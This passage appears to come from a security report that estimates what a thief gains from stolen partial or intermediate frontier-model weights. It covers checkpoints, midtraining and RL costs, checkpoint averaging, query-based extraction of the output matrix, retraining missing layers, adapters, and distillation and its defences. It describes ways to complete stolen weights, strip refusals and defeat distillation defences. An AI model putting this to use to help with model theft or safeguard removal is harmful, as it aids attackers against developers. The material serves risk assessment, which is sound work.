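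Leading companies rarely publish checkpoints from the middle of a training run, so the evidence comes from fully open models. For years, researchers usually used Pythia, a suite released in 2023. But Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, so researchers can't use its checkpoints to find when a model starts to score above chance. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a modern replacement with five small models and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints.

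Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, tested larger Ai2 models at many points in training. They gave each checkpoint a goal, such as selling a share of an apartment, and asked for a procedure with a set number of steps. A judge model checked each procedure for mistakes serious enough to prevent someone from reaching the goal. The table gives the percentage of procedures without such a mistake.

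| Point in training | Olmo 2 32B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 10% | 9.3 | 11.6 | 17.1 |
| 20% | 8.9 | 13.4 | 21.5 |
| 40% | 9.4 | 13.5 | 22.3 |
| 60% | 12.5 | 17.9 | 25.2 |
| 80% | 12.6 | 17.4 | 29.1 |
| 100% | 15.0 | 17.2 | 32.3 |
| After the final phase with curated data | 32.3 | 21.5 | 35.2 |
| After post-training | 40.1 | 29.8 | 42.5 |

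A second set of scores in the paper is usually a few points higher but has the same pattern.

Olmo 3 32B reached half of its end-of-pretraining score in the first tenth of the run. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing in the last 40% of its run. By contrast, Olmo 2 32B gained only about six points in the 90% of pretraining before the short final phase, then more than doubled its score in that phase.

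A copy taken early in training can look more capable than it is. After 5% of pretraining, Olmo 3 32B wrote the requested number of steps 98% of the time, but only 13% of its procedures would have worked. Small models may never do well on a test like this. When the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 finished pretraining, only 1% of its procedures would have worked.

### The final phase of pretraining

Developers usually end pretraining by training on a smaller set of carefully chosen text, rich in mathematics, code and worked answers, while lowering the learning rate. Many call this stage midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues compared several open models before and after midtraining. The Math and Code columns are averages over several tests.

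| Model | Extra tokens, compared with pretraining | Math | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 2% | 23.5 → 59.8 | 19.8 → 31.9 | 62.3 → 66.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 4% | 48.4 → 69.7 | 29.8 → 39.7 | 71.7 → 76.9 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 9% | 33.2 → 53.9 | 16.0 → 20.5 | 72.3 → 75.0 |
| Marin 32B | 20% | 25.8 → 49.3 | 13.9 → 30.8 | 69.5 → 75.7 |

A thief who took Olmo 3 32B just before this phase would have had a model with 90% of its later MMLU score, measured above random guessing, but only 69% of its later mathematics score. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures would have been 89% and 39%.

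Most of the gain in mathematics comes from the data, not the falling learning rate. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the phase on an earlier checkpoint with a mix that left out mathematics, code and reasoning examples. The Math average was 27.5, compared with 57.3 for the full mix, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests were almost the same.

A thief is unlikely to have the developer's curated data but could use a public substitute, such as the 100-billion-token mix that Ai2 used for Olmo 3 and has published. Midtraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about a day and a half on 1,024 chips, which costs roughly $74,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining cost about $1.95 million at the same price. A company's private mix may be better, particularly for specialized skills, but the public mix would probably provide much of the same improvement.

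Later training can also lower some scores, so an earlier checkpoint may be more useful to a thief who wants one particular skill. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports that two models scored worse after midtraining on tests of common sense (HellaSwag), trivia (Jeopardy) and word prediction (LAMBADA). Olmo 3 32B's Math average fell from 69.7 to 61.4 when Ai2 trained it to handle longer documents.

### Why several late copies can be worth more than one

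While the learning rate is high, each update overshoots a little, so the weights keep jumping around a good setting. Lowering the rate lets them settle, and averaging several checkpoints has a similar effect.

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint $\theta_0$ and then three more, with total changes $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ between them. The average of the four is

$$\frac{\theta_0 + \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3}{4} = \theta_0 + \tfrac{3}{4}u_1 + \tfrac{2}{4}u_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}u_3$$

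In an equal average of successive checkpoints, later updates count for less, much as if the developer had been lowering the learning rate. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that weighted averages can imitate other schedules for lowering the rate. The match is approximate, because training at a lower rate would have produced different updates.

*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), from ByteDance, reports the first detailed tests of checkpoint averaging on large models. Averaging checkpoints from the phase with a constant learning rate raised a 100-billion-parameter model's score on the programming test HumanEval from 54.3% to 61.6%. The researchers also split one 13-billion-parameter run in two after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both branches on 250 billion more, lowering the learning rate in one and keeping it constant in the other. The average of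 the constant-rate checkpoints beat the lowered-rate branch at first and roughly matched it later.

Tian and colleagues, at Ant Group, found that averaging checkpoints worked slightly better than lowering the learning rate. They started from a 16-billion-parameter model that had been trained on 10.2 trillion tokens and trained two branches on 400 billion tokens of curated data. The averaged branch scored 63.95 across their tests, and the branch with a falling learning rate scored 62.67. Because both branches used the curated data, averaging replaced only the falling rate. A thief with ten late copies still has to pay for midtraining to get the gains in mathematics.

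NVIDIA's results on a larger run are more mixed. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 25 trillion tokens, with a falling learning rate for the last 5 trillion. During the constant-rate phase, the best average of several checkpoints beat the latest single checkpoint by 2 to 4 points across 12 tests. This advantage had almost vanished by the end of the run. In trials on a smaller model, averaging beat lowering the learning rate over about 500 billion tokens, but not over 1 trillion or more.

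Averaging copies helps only if they come from late enough in training. ByteDance's researchers found that averaging widely spaced checkpoints from early in training gave a worse model than the latest checkpoint alone, because the weights were still changing too much. Late in training, averaging more copies helped, though 15 copies beat three by only about a point. The best spacing between copies was wider for larger models, reaching about 80 billion tokens for the 100-billion-parameter model. How much each copy counts in the average matters less late in training, and *Extra-Merge* (2026) uses an equal average as its baseline.

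By averaging the extra copies, the thief can skip a period of training at a falling learning rate. Nemotron 3 Super uses 12 billion of its weights for each token, so training it this way on 250 billion tokens would cost about $25,000 at the chip speed and price assumed earlier, and the full 5 trillion would cost about $500,000. The lower figure is the better estimate of the saving because averaging matched only the shorter periods of training. The saving matters most to a thief who has the hardware to run a model but not to train one, since averaging requires no training.

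### What a base model lacks

Base models are more useful than they used to be, because developers now put some post-training material into pretraining. Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes instructions with answers and examples of step-by-step reasoning. In a comparison on one intermediate mix, adding this material raised base-model scores in every group, with Math rising from 43.1 to 48.7.

Ai2 turned the Olmo 3 32B base model into a reasoning model in three stages. It first trained the model on 2.25 million example answers, many of them written by other models, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. Ai2 released the model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued to 2,300 steps and released a second version.

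| Test | After example answers | After answer pairs | After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

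A copy stolen after training on example answers would have had most of the finished model's ability in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but only about half its score for following precise instructions. Scores were still rising when Ai2 stopped training for lack of computing power.

The early stages are cheap. One training run on the example answers cost about $18,000, using 256 chips for 36 hours, and a run on the answer pairs cost at most about $2,300. The extra 1,550 steps of reinforcement learning cost about $226,000, using 224 chips for 21 days. At that rate, all 2,300 steps would cost about $335,000. Even reinforcement learning can be cheap for small models. Ai2 applied it directly to the 2.7-billion-parameter Olmicro base model and raised its score on MATH-500 from 37.4% to 77.3%, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026).

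These prices assume that the thief gets each stage right the first time, which Ai2 didn't and most thieves wouldn't. Ai2 tried several learning rates for each base model, lost at least a day to unstable runs, and spent about nine days on post-training before the first release. Using its whole cluster for that time would cost about $440,000. Ai2 has also estimated that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If the same share applied to post-training, a thief whose final runs cost $360,000 would spend about $2 million in all. Ai2 publishes its data, code and settings, which would spare a thief much of this exploration.

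A thief using a public recipe won't reproduce a leading company's private post-training, but may still get a better model from a strong stolen base model than the same recipe would produce from a public base model. Chang and colleagues found that better base checkpoints consistently led to better models after reinforcement learning.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. If it only adds reliability, a thief with the base model can partly make up for the missing training by trying each problem many times.

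Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

The thief has to pay for all these attempts and then recognize the right answer. Recognizing it is easy if a program can check the answer, as when code has to pass a test, but much harder for a research plan.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports the view that the ability is already in the base model. On several mathematics tests, models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when allowed a few attempts, but the base models caught up and then passed them when allowed tens or hundreds. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites later work by Morris and colleagues that also suggests reinforcement learning mostly activates or rearranges existing capabilities and adds little new knowledge.

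The main objection is that a base model with enough attempts can get the right answer by luck. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would have a 63% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct. By that measure, the trained models could do better at every number of attempts. Epoch AI argues that scaling up reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not do before, no matter how much computing they used to answer.

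Both sides may be right about different models. The 2025 experiments that favour base models used short mathematics problems. A leading model in 2026 may have had far more reinforcement learning than the models in those experiments, much of it on long tasks with tools. Making many attempts is a poor substitute for that training on long tasks, because a model that succeeds 2% of the time needs 50 attempts per success on average, and each attempt may take hours. A stolen base model would therefore probably perform much worse than the finished model on long tasks, even if it can match it on short problems that a program can check.

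### How much is left to pay for

No leading developer appears to publish how it splits its computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning's share has clearly grown. In June 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis described spending on it as generally small, especially compared with pretraining. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported for the same firm that reinforcement learning was producing major gains and that labs were focused on scaling it up.

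The highest specific figure is for Composer 1.5, a model from the coding company Cursor. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that the model used more computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base model. Digital Applied concludes that the same is now true at leading labs, but one coding model is weak evidence for that.

Reinforcement learning's share of training cost is also larger than its share of computing, because it spends much of its time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation in reinforcement learning costs twice as much as one in pretraining, so if reinforcement learning made up half of the operations, it would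 account for two thirds of the cost.

The next table shows how much this matters. The middle column uses the Olmo 3 32B costs above, with one run of each post-training stage, and reinforcement learning makes up 14% of the total. The last column assumes that reinforcement learning costs as much as everything else combined, and keeps the other costs in the same proportion to each other.

| Copy stolen | Cost remaining, with Olmo 3's split | Cost remaining, if half goes on reinforcement learning |
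|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the way through pretraining | 92% | 95% |
| End of pretraining, before midtraining | 20% | 53% |
| Finished base model | 15% | 50% |
| Just before reinforcement learning | 14% | 50% |

If a model cost $50 million to train and has no cheaper substitute, its finished base model would be worth about $43 million in the first case and $25 million in the second. The early copy would be worth $2 million to $4 million. These figures assume that the thief completes every stage. A thief willing to accept a weaker model could stop early and pay less. Restarting without the optimizer state would add little to the cost.

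A base model can also stay valuable as it ages. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever larger pretraining runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning on an existing model. Composer 1.5, for example, was reportedly built on its predecessor's base model with 20 times as much reinforcement learning. An assessor should therefore check whether the developer's current products still use the stolen base model.

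### Copies that haven't learned to refuse

A base model will often continue a dangerous document as readily as a harmless one, because refusals come mainly from post-training. Copies from partway through post-training may also refuse less often than the finished model. Olmo 3 32B made most of its improvement on safety tests in the last 1,550 steps of reinforcement learning, after it had already gained most of its ability in mathematics and programming.

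A copy taken before safety training is only slightly more useful than a finished model to a skilled thief who wants help with something harmful, because anyone who can train a model can usually remove its refusals for little money. A state that wants a model for AI research may not care whether the copy has had safety training. A rival that wants to sell an assistant would have to add the missing training, but public data exists for that. Safety examples made up less than 4% of the example answers Ai2 used for Olmo 3 32B.

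The lack of refusals matters most when someone publishes the copy or passes it to people who can run a model but not retrain it. A finished model would refuse some of their requests. A base model is harder for them to use, because it may continue a question instead of answering it. A copy from late in post-training is the greater concern, since it already works as an assistant and may still refuse too few requests.

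## Filling the gap from the live model or from public models

A thief with part of a model may be able to get the rest from the live model or a public one. If the developer still sells access to the model, the thief can train replacements for the missing layers on its answers. In published tests, a few tens of thousands of answers were enough to replace a large model's top layers fairly well but did not help replace its bottom layers. If the developer started from an open-weight model, the thief can download the original and use its layers, which is the better option. Rivals also train good models on answers from another company's model without stealing any weights, which lowers the worth of many fragments.

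### What queries alone can recover

A thief can calculate one of a model's matrices, the output matrix, directly from the model's answers. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered this matrix from two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. They estimated that recovering it from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

The method works because the output matrix calculates all the scores from a much shorter vector. In the 80-layer Llama model, the matrix turns a vector of 8,192 numbers into a list of 128,256 scores, one for every token in the vocabulary, so the lists can vary in only 8,192 independent ways. Someone who collects enough lists can find the vector's length by counting those ways, and can work out the matrix up to a change of coordinates. A thief who already has the layers below could work out the coordinates too.

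The attack needs a service that reveals something about the model's scores, and OpenAI and Google restricted their services after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. It also recovers only the last matrix. Nobody appears to have calculated the inner layers of a large language model this way, so a thief who is missing those has to train new ones.

### Training replacement layers on the model's answers

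The most relevant experiments come from research on protecting models that run on a customer's own machines. Some customers, such as hospitals, can't send their data to an outside company, so a developer might install the model on site and lock a few layers inside secure hardware. The customer can then read most of the weights but not all of them, much like a thief with an incomplete copy.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how well an attacker could replace the locked layers in five models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*. The attacker knows the whole model's design and all the exposed weights, and can query the complete model. The researchers filled the gap with random weights, then trained on the complete model's answers to 51,000 prompts, half from practice questions for MMLU and half from Alpaca, a public set of instructions.

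They tried three ways of training. The first adjusted every layer, old and new, to match the complete model's answers. The second adjusted only the new layers. The third trained the new layers to produce the same vectors as the locked layers, without using the final answers. An attacker can see those vectors when the locked hardware passes them to the exposed layers, but a thief who queries an ordinary online service can't.

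The table shows scores for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the first kind of training. The recovery ratio is for the copy without the top two layers, and the guessing score is taken as 25% for the first two tests and 0% for the others.

| Test | Original | Top two layers withheld | Recovery ratio | Bottom two withheld | All 80 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.1% | 63.6% | 101% | 23.2% | 23.0% |
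| HellaSwag (common sense) | 82.2% | 79.5% | 95% | 25.8% | 26.7% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 73.5% | 52.7% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25.0% | 13.4% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 53.2% | 27.8% | 52% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing the top two layers cost less than $50 in computing at the prices assumed earlier, because the prompts were at most 512 tokens long and training took three passes through them. The copy matched the original on MMLU, although training on MMLU questions must have helped, and it recovered about half of the original's ability in mathematics and programming. Most of its factual knowledge must have come from the surviving 78 layers, because a model with random weights learned no trivia from the same training.

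Without the bottom two layers, the copy was no better than one with no original weights. The other two kinds of training gave almost the same result. Huang and colleagues conclude that securing 2 of the 80 layers protects the model about as well as securing all of them.

On average, the copy without the bottom two layers scores 22% of what the original does, and the copy without the top two scores 75%. These figures include points a copy would get by guessing, so even a useless copy scores above 20%.

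The two useless copies score the same only because both perform at chance. A model with 78 intact layers could be much closer to working than one with none, but these scores wouldn't show it. The copy with all 80 layers withheld is also a poor approximation of a real attack that uses only queries, because an attacker would train an open-weight model on the answers instead of starting from random weights.

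### Whether the bottom layers are really harder to replace

Huang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the bottom layers matter more. It describes a simplified model in which each layer turns the tokens' vectors $X$ into

$$X + SX$$

where $S$ holds the attention weights. Each layer thus adds to every token's vector a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, which tends to make them more alike. The part that all the vectors have in common doubles at every layer. The part that differs between tokens grows by a factor of at most $1+\beta$, where $\beta$ is less than 1.

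A replacement layer that isn't exactly right adds a little to the common part, and every layer above it doubles that error. Suppose the error is 1% as large as the differences between tokens and $\beta$ is 0.5. After 40 more layers, the common part is about 1,000 times as large as the differences. All the tokens then look the same to the rest of the model. If the replaced layer is a fraction $\alpha$ of the way up an extremely deep model, the error wins whenever

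$$\alpha < 1 - \log_2(1+\beta)$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, this covers the bottom 41% of the layers, or about the first 33 of 80. An error above that point has too few layers left to grow in.

The theorem is weak evidence about real models. It assumes infinitely many layers and leaves out the feed-forward parts, which hold most of the weights. The proof also assumes that every token receives the same total attention, which isn't true in practice. Any error grows without limit over infinitely many layers, so a nearly perfect replacement fails as badly as a random one. Even the intact original would fail on almost any input, because its vectors normally share a component from the start, and that component also doubles at every layer.

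The experiments do show that layers become easier to replace partway up some models, but the point at which this happens varies. When Huang and colleagues replaced one layer at a time in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the copies stayed near the level of guessing until the replaced layer was around the 14th. In Mistral 7B, which also has 32 layers, the change came around the 24th. In the two Phi models, only the lowest pair of layers gave strong protection. In the much smaller OPT-350M, the middle layers were the hardest to replace.

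Even some of these failures probably reflect the method. A thief who is missing one middle layer can skip it, and layer-removal experiments suggest that this often lowers MMLU scores only slightly. A layer of random weights adds noise to every vector that passes through it, so it can do more harm than leaving the layer out. When Huang and colleagues replaced only the 31st layer of Mistral 7B and trained the whole copy, its GSM8K score fell from 38.2% to 0.3%. The result for the bottom two layers is more believable, because models also do very badly without their first layer.

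### Whether a larger budget would change the result

Huang and colleagues raised the number of prompts for Llama 2 7B from 51,000 to 500,000. The next table gives their average ratio, on which a useless copy scores about 25%.

| Prompts | Top layer withheld | Bottom layer withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 | 86.5% | 25.3% |
| 100,000 | 89.1% | 25.3% |
| 200,000 | 91.3% | 25.2% |
| 300,000 | 94.5% | 25.5% |
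| 500,000 | 96.9% | 25.8% |

Even with ten times as many prompts, the copy without its bottom layer did not seem close to recovering. Its MMLU score rose only from 24.3% to 26.4%, and it still solved no GSM8K problems.

But 500,000 prompts is still little data. At 512 tokens each, they contain at most 256 million tokens, about 0.01% of what Meta used to train Llama 2. NVIDIA used 94 billion tokens to repair a Llama model with half its layers missing. Buying that many tokens at $10 per million would cost a thief $940,000, which is a lot for a lone hacker but not for a company or a state.

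The researchers' method of choosing which layers to lock also suggests that the training was too short. They replace a set of layers with random weights and measure the error in predicting text before any retraining. In the larger models, this starting error predicted the final scores very well, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.98 for the average over all tests. They justify the method by arguing that training on a small set of prompts barely moves the weights, which may be true of 51,000 prompts but not of a repair with a thousand times as much text.

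An experiment described earlier also gives some direct evidence that a model can recover from a broken input. Researchers gave Llama 3.2 3B an entirely new embedding table and output matrix, so every layer at first received unfamiliar vectors, as happens when the bottom layers are missing. Training against the original model then brought it close to its old scores.

The best counterargument comes from the third kind of training, in which the researchers trained the new layers to produce the exact vectors needed. After 30 passes through the prompts, the copy was still useless. Two layers are only 2.5% of the model, so this should have been the easiest version of the task. One possible reason, which nobody appears to have checked, is that the training minimized the average squared error, which a few unusually large numbers in the vectors can dominate.

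A budget of tens of billions of tokens would probably restore most of a model that lacks only its bottom two layers. This is a judgement based on other kinds of repair, and no published test has used a budget near that size on this kind of gap. For a thief who can make only a few hundred thousand queries, the existing results still apply, and the bottom of the model is the worst part to be missing.

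### Starting from a public model

Random weights are a poor starting point if something better is available. *An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging to Model Clone Attacks* (Wu, Hao and Lim, ICML 2026) tests attackers who can start from a public model. It uses versions of CLIP, an openly released model that relates images to text.

In the paper's scenario, several organizations each fine-tune the same public model for their own task, then merge their models to combine what they have learned. Each organization shares the lower 75% of its model's layers and keeps the rest private. One participant tries to copy another's private layers by sending about 100 images to the victim's model and training a substitute on the answers.

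The researchers varied three things the attacker might know: the victim's own shared layers rather than only the merged version, the design of the private layers, and a sample of the victim's training data. An attacker who knew the design could start from the public model's weights for the private layers, while one who didn't had to make up a substitute. The table gives the copied model's accuracy for the largest version of CLIP on two tasks, sorting photographs by texture and classifying satellite images. Guessing scores about 2% on the first and about 10% on the second.

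| Victim's shared layers | Design of private layers | Some training data | Textures | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Unknown | No | 1.9% | 14.7% |
| Known | Unknown | No | 2.4% | 23.6% |
| Unknown | Unknown | Yes | 20.5% | 59.7% |
| Known | Unknown | Yes | 31.2% | 79.4% |
| Unknown | Known | No | 65.4% | 93.8% |
| Unknown | Known | Yes | 82.8% | 73.4% |
| Known | Known | No | 97.9% | 52.5% |
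| Known | Known | Yes | 98.2% | 63.2% |

On the texture task, an attacker with three quarters of the victim's layers but no public weights to start from reached 2.4% accuracy, no better than guessing. Adding the public weights raised accuracy to 97.9%. Two standard query-based attacks, Knockoff and JBDA, scored 2.1% and 3.2% on the same task.

The pattern isn't consistent. On satellite images, the attacker did worse with the victim's shared layers than without them, although the same knowledge gave more than 98% with both smaller versions of CLIP. For the smallest version on textures, the shared layers mattered more than the design, giving 37.3% by themselves compared with 2.7% for the design. Wu and colleagues advise organizations to protect their shared layers and training data before the design of their private layers, but the results for the largest version on textures support the opposite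 priority.

These attackers needed about 100 queries, while Huang and colleagues used 51,000 and often failed. The comparison isn't fair, since choosing among 47 textures is far simpler than writing a program, and the missing layers were at the top. But the public weights clearly helped a lot. The private layers differed from the public ones only by what fine-tuning had changed, so the attacker had to learn a small correction instead of a whole set of layers.

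### When the secret is a difference from a public model

Many companies build their products on open-weight models. The leaked miqu model, for example, was a version of Llama 2 that Mistral had trained further. If $W_0$ is a public matrix and $W$ is the company's version of it, only the difference $W - W_0$ is secret. A thief who lacks some of the company's layers can use the public ones instead and lose only the company's changes to those layers.

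If a thief fills one missing shard of eight from the public version, the resulting copy is about 35% as far from the company's model as the public model is, by the arithmetic used earlier for mismatched checkpoints. This assumes that fine-tuning changed all the shards by similar amounts. The pieces should fit together reasonably well because both models come from the same training run.

*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how little protection a gap gives in this situation. It reviews research from 2018 to 2023 on running part of a model in secure hardware on a user's device and leaving the rest exposed. Different schemes shielded the top, middle or bottom layers, the largest weights, or the non-linear steps. The researchers built one example of each and attacked it with the help of public models. The attacker could make queries equal in number to less than 1% of the training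 data.

When the whole model was shielded, the attacker could learn only from its answers. Models stolen under the partial schemes were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as models built from answers alone, compared with 4.57 times when nothing was shielded. The best partial scheme therefore left the attacker with 84% of the accuracy available from a complete copy, and the worst left nearly 100%.

Li and colleagues blame the practice of fine-tuning a whole model before choosing which part to hide. Fine-tuning the whole model spreads the private information through all the weights, so any exposed part contains some of it. They also found no single choice of what to hide that worked across different models and datasets. A partial theft from a fine-tuned model is therefore likely to include some of the private information, whichever files the thief took. However, much of this evidence comes from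 image models and from attackers who wanted to copy a fairly narrow ability.

Their solution is for the developer to leave a public model unchanged, add small private pieces, and train only those pieces on the private data. The public part then reveals nothing secret, and stealing it is pointless because anyone can download it. They report that this protects the model as well as shielding all of it would. But it concentrates everything worth stealing in a small part of the system.

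### When the whole prize fits in a small file

Developers often fine-tune large models in a similar way, by training an adapter. The most common kind, called LoRA, leaves each original matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + UV$$

If $W_0$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, $U$ might have 8 columns and $V$ 8 rows. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 67 million in $W_0$. This 8 is called the rank, and developers raise it to let the adapter learn more.

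A rank-8 adapter that covers every attention and feed-forward matrix in the 80-layer Llama model takes up 207 MB in 16-bit form, or 0.15% of the model's 141 GB. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a rank-16 adapter that covers only two of the attention matrices in each layer takes up 14 MB. Typical sizes are therefore roughly 10 to 200 MB, but some are much larger. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B with a rank-96 adapter, which would take up about 2.5 GB if it covered every matrix.

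A small adapter can greatly change what a model can do. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for several fields with adapters of at most 160 MB each. One raised the model's score on a set of legal questions from 51.8% to 90.5%, and another raised it on a financial test from 38.7% to 84.1%. Gains in mathematics and programming were smaller, at 9 and 8 points.

These adapters would be worth almost nothing to a thief, because the training data is public and anyone could cheaply recreate them. An adapter of the same size could be worth millions if the developer trained it on confidential records, or with months of reinforcement learning that no one else has done. A thief who steals such an adapter can download the other 99.85% of the model.

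The value of an incomplete adapter is harder to judge because it depends on which parts are missing. If the thief has the adapter for 70 of the 80 layers, the other ten can run as they do in the public model, and the copy probably keeps some of the new skill. If the thief has every $U$ but no $V$, they can't calculate the changes, so half the adapter's bytes give them none of the skill. Either transfer is small enough that it could look like a few photographs in a traffic log.

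### Distillation without any stolen weights

Some companies seem to get much of what they want from a rival's model without a break-in. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

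According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. The companies also sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that an earlier White House memo alleged the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

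The agencies believe distillation has greatly shortened these companies' development time and lowered their costs. They say Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. A later model in that series, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the open-weight model that trailed closed ones by about three months. If the agencies are right, distillation helped Moonshot get that close without stealing any weights.

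But the advisory doesn't measure how much of any model's ability came from distillation, and some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released the original R1 in early 2025, before either model existed, so the agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. Others have disputed the original accusation against DeepSeek.

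The distilled text was probably used for post-training. Ten billion tokens is less than 0.1% of the 15 trillion that Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B. That is plenty for post-training but far too little to replace pretraining, so the companies still needed base models of their own. The advisory also mostly lists skills that come from post-training, such as software engineering, tool use and step-by-step reasoning.

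### How well developers can prevent distillation

Developers try to make their models' answers less useful for training. The agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, improving detection, and sharing more information between companies. Many developers also show users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers test distillation defences too early. Tests usually measure the copied model right after distillation, but a serious rival would then train it with reinforcement learning. In the paper's experiments, distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either one alone. Distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably.

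The first defence tested alters the original model's answers to harm any model trained on them. Its two milder settings lowered the original's performance by 10% and 30%. With these settings, the copies were clearly worse after distillation, but almost all of the difference disappeared after reinforcement learning. A much stronger setting did lasting damage to the copies, but it also lowered the original's performance by 86%, so no developer could use it in a product.

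Summaries didn't protect the reasoning either. The researchers collected summaries and final answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and had a weak open-weight model expand them into full-length reasoning. They had also extracted the real hidden reasoning from Claude and GPT by another method, so for those two they could compare the results of training on each. After reinforcement learning, models trained on the expanded summaries did about as well as models trained on the real reasoning.

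These tests covered only mathematics, and the models that went through reinforcement learning after distillation had at most 3 billion parameters. The results don't show that a rival could copy a leading model's ability to carry out a day's work. Javaheri and colleagues expect the same approach to work for long programming tasks, partly because an agent reveals many intermediate results, but they didn't test it.

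They are more hopeful about defences that look for patterns across many requests, although they found no sign that developers can yet do this in real time. Refusing to answer questions on a whole subject can also work. Claude Fable 5's safeguards against answering cybersecurity questions reportedly defeated a rival's attempt to distil its cybersecurity skills.

### What a fragment adds to distillation

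Access to the live model lowers both costs in the formula for a fragment's worth, $A - R$. The thief can use the model to repair the fragment, which lowers $R$, but anyone with access can also use it to manage without a fragment, which lowers $A$. Access therefore raises the fragment's worth only if $R$ falls by more than $A$.

No one appears to have run the experiment that would settle how much fragments help, in which two attackers get the same answers from a large model, but one starts from part of that model and the other from the best open-weight model. Huang and colleagues compared a fragment with random weights, which exaggerates the fragment's benefit.

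A rival with a good base model probably gains little from a fragment that needs much repair. It can already train its own model on the live model's answers, without the legal risk of using stolen weights. A nearly complete fragment is worth more, because it holds knowledge and skills that billions of tokens of answers can't fully convey. If only the top two layers are missing, a few tens of thousands of answers restore much of the model, and no published distillation comes close to that result for the same price.

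The fragment also matters more when the developer's service refuses the requests the thief cares about. A thief who wants a model for hacking can't easily distil that ability from a service that won't answer hacking questions, but the ability is still in the stolen weights. The thief can train the missing layers on the service's answers to harmless questions, then remove the refusals from the repaired copy. No one has shown that this would restore the hacking ability, but an assessor shouldn't assume that refusals protect a model whose weights have partly leaked.

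If the developer hasn't released the model, the thief can't use its answers to repair the fragment, which raises $R$. But no one outside the company can distill the model either, so $A$ rises too, probably by more. A released model from the same family may still help with the repair. If the unreleased model is a further-trained version of one that the public can query, training the new layers on the older version's answers could complete most of the repair, and the fragment would supply what the developer had added since.

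## Rating the severity of a partial theft

After a break-in, a developer has to rate the theft's severity within days, usually before it knows exactly which files the thief took. None of the three main sets of rules on reporting stolen weights specifies whether stealing part of a model counts the same as stealing all of it. Under two of them, a developer doesn't have to report even a complete theft unless someone gets hurt. A developer therefore needs its own way to rate an incomplete copy.

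### What the law counts as a theft of weights

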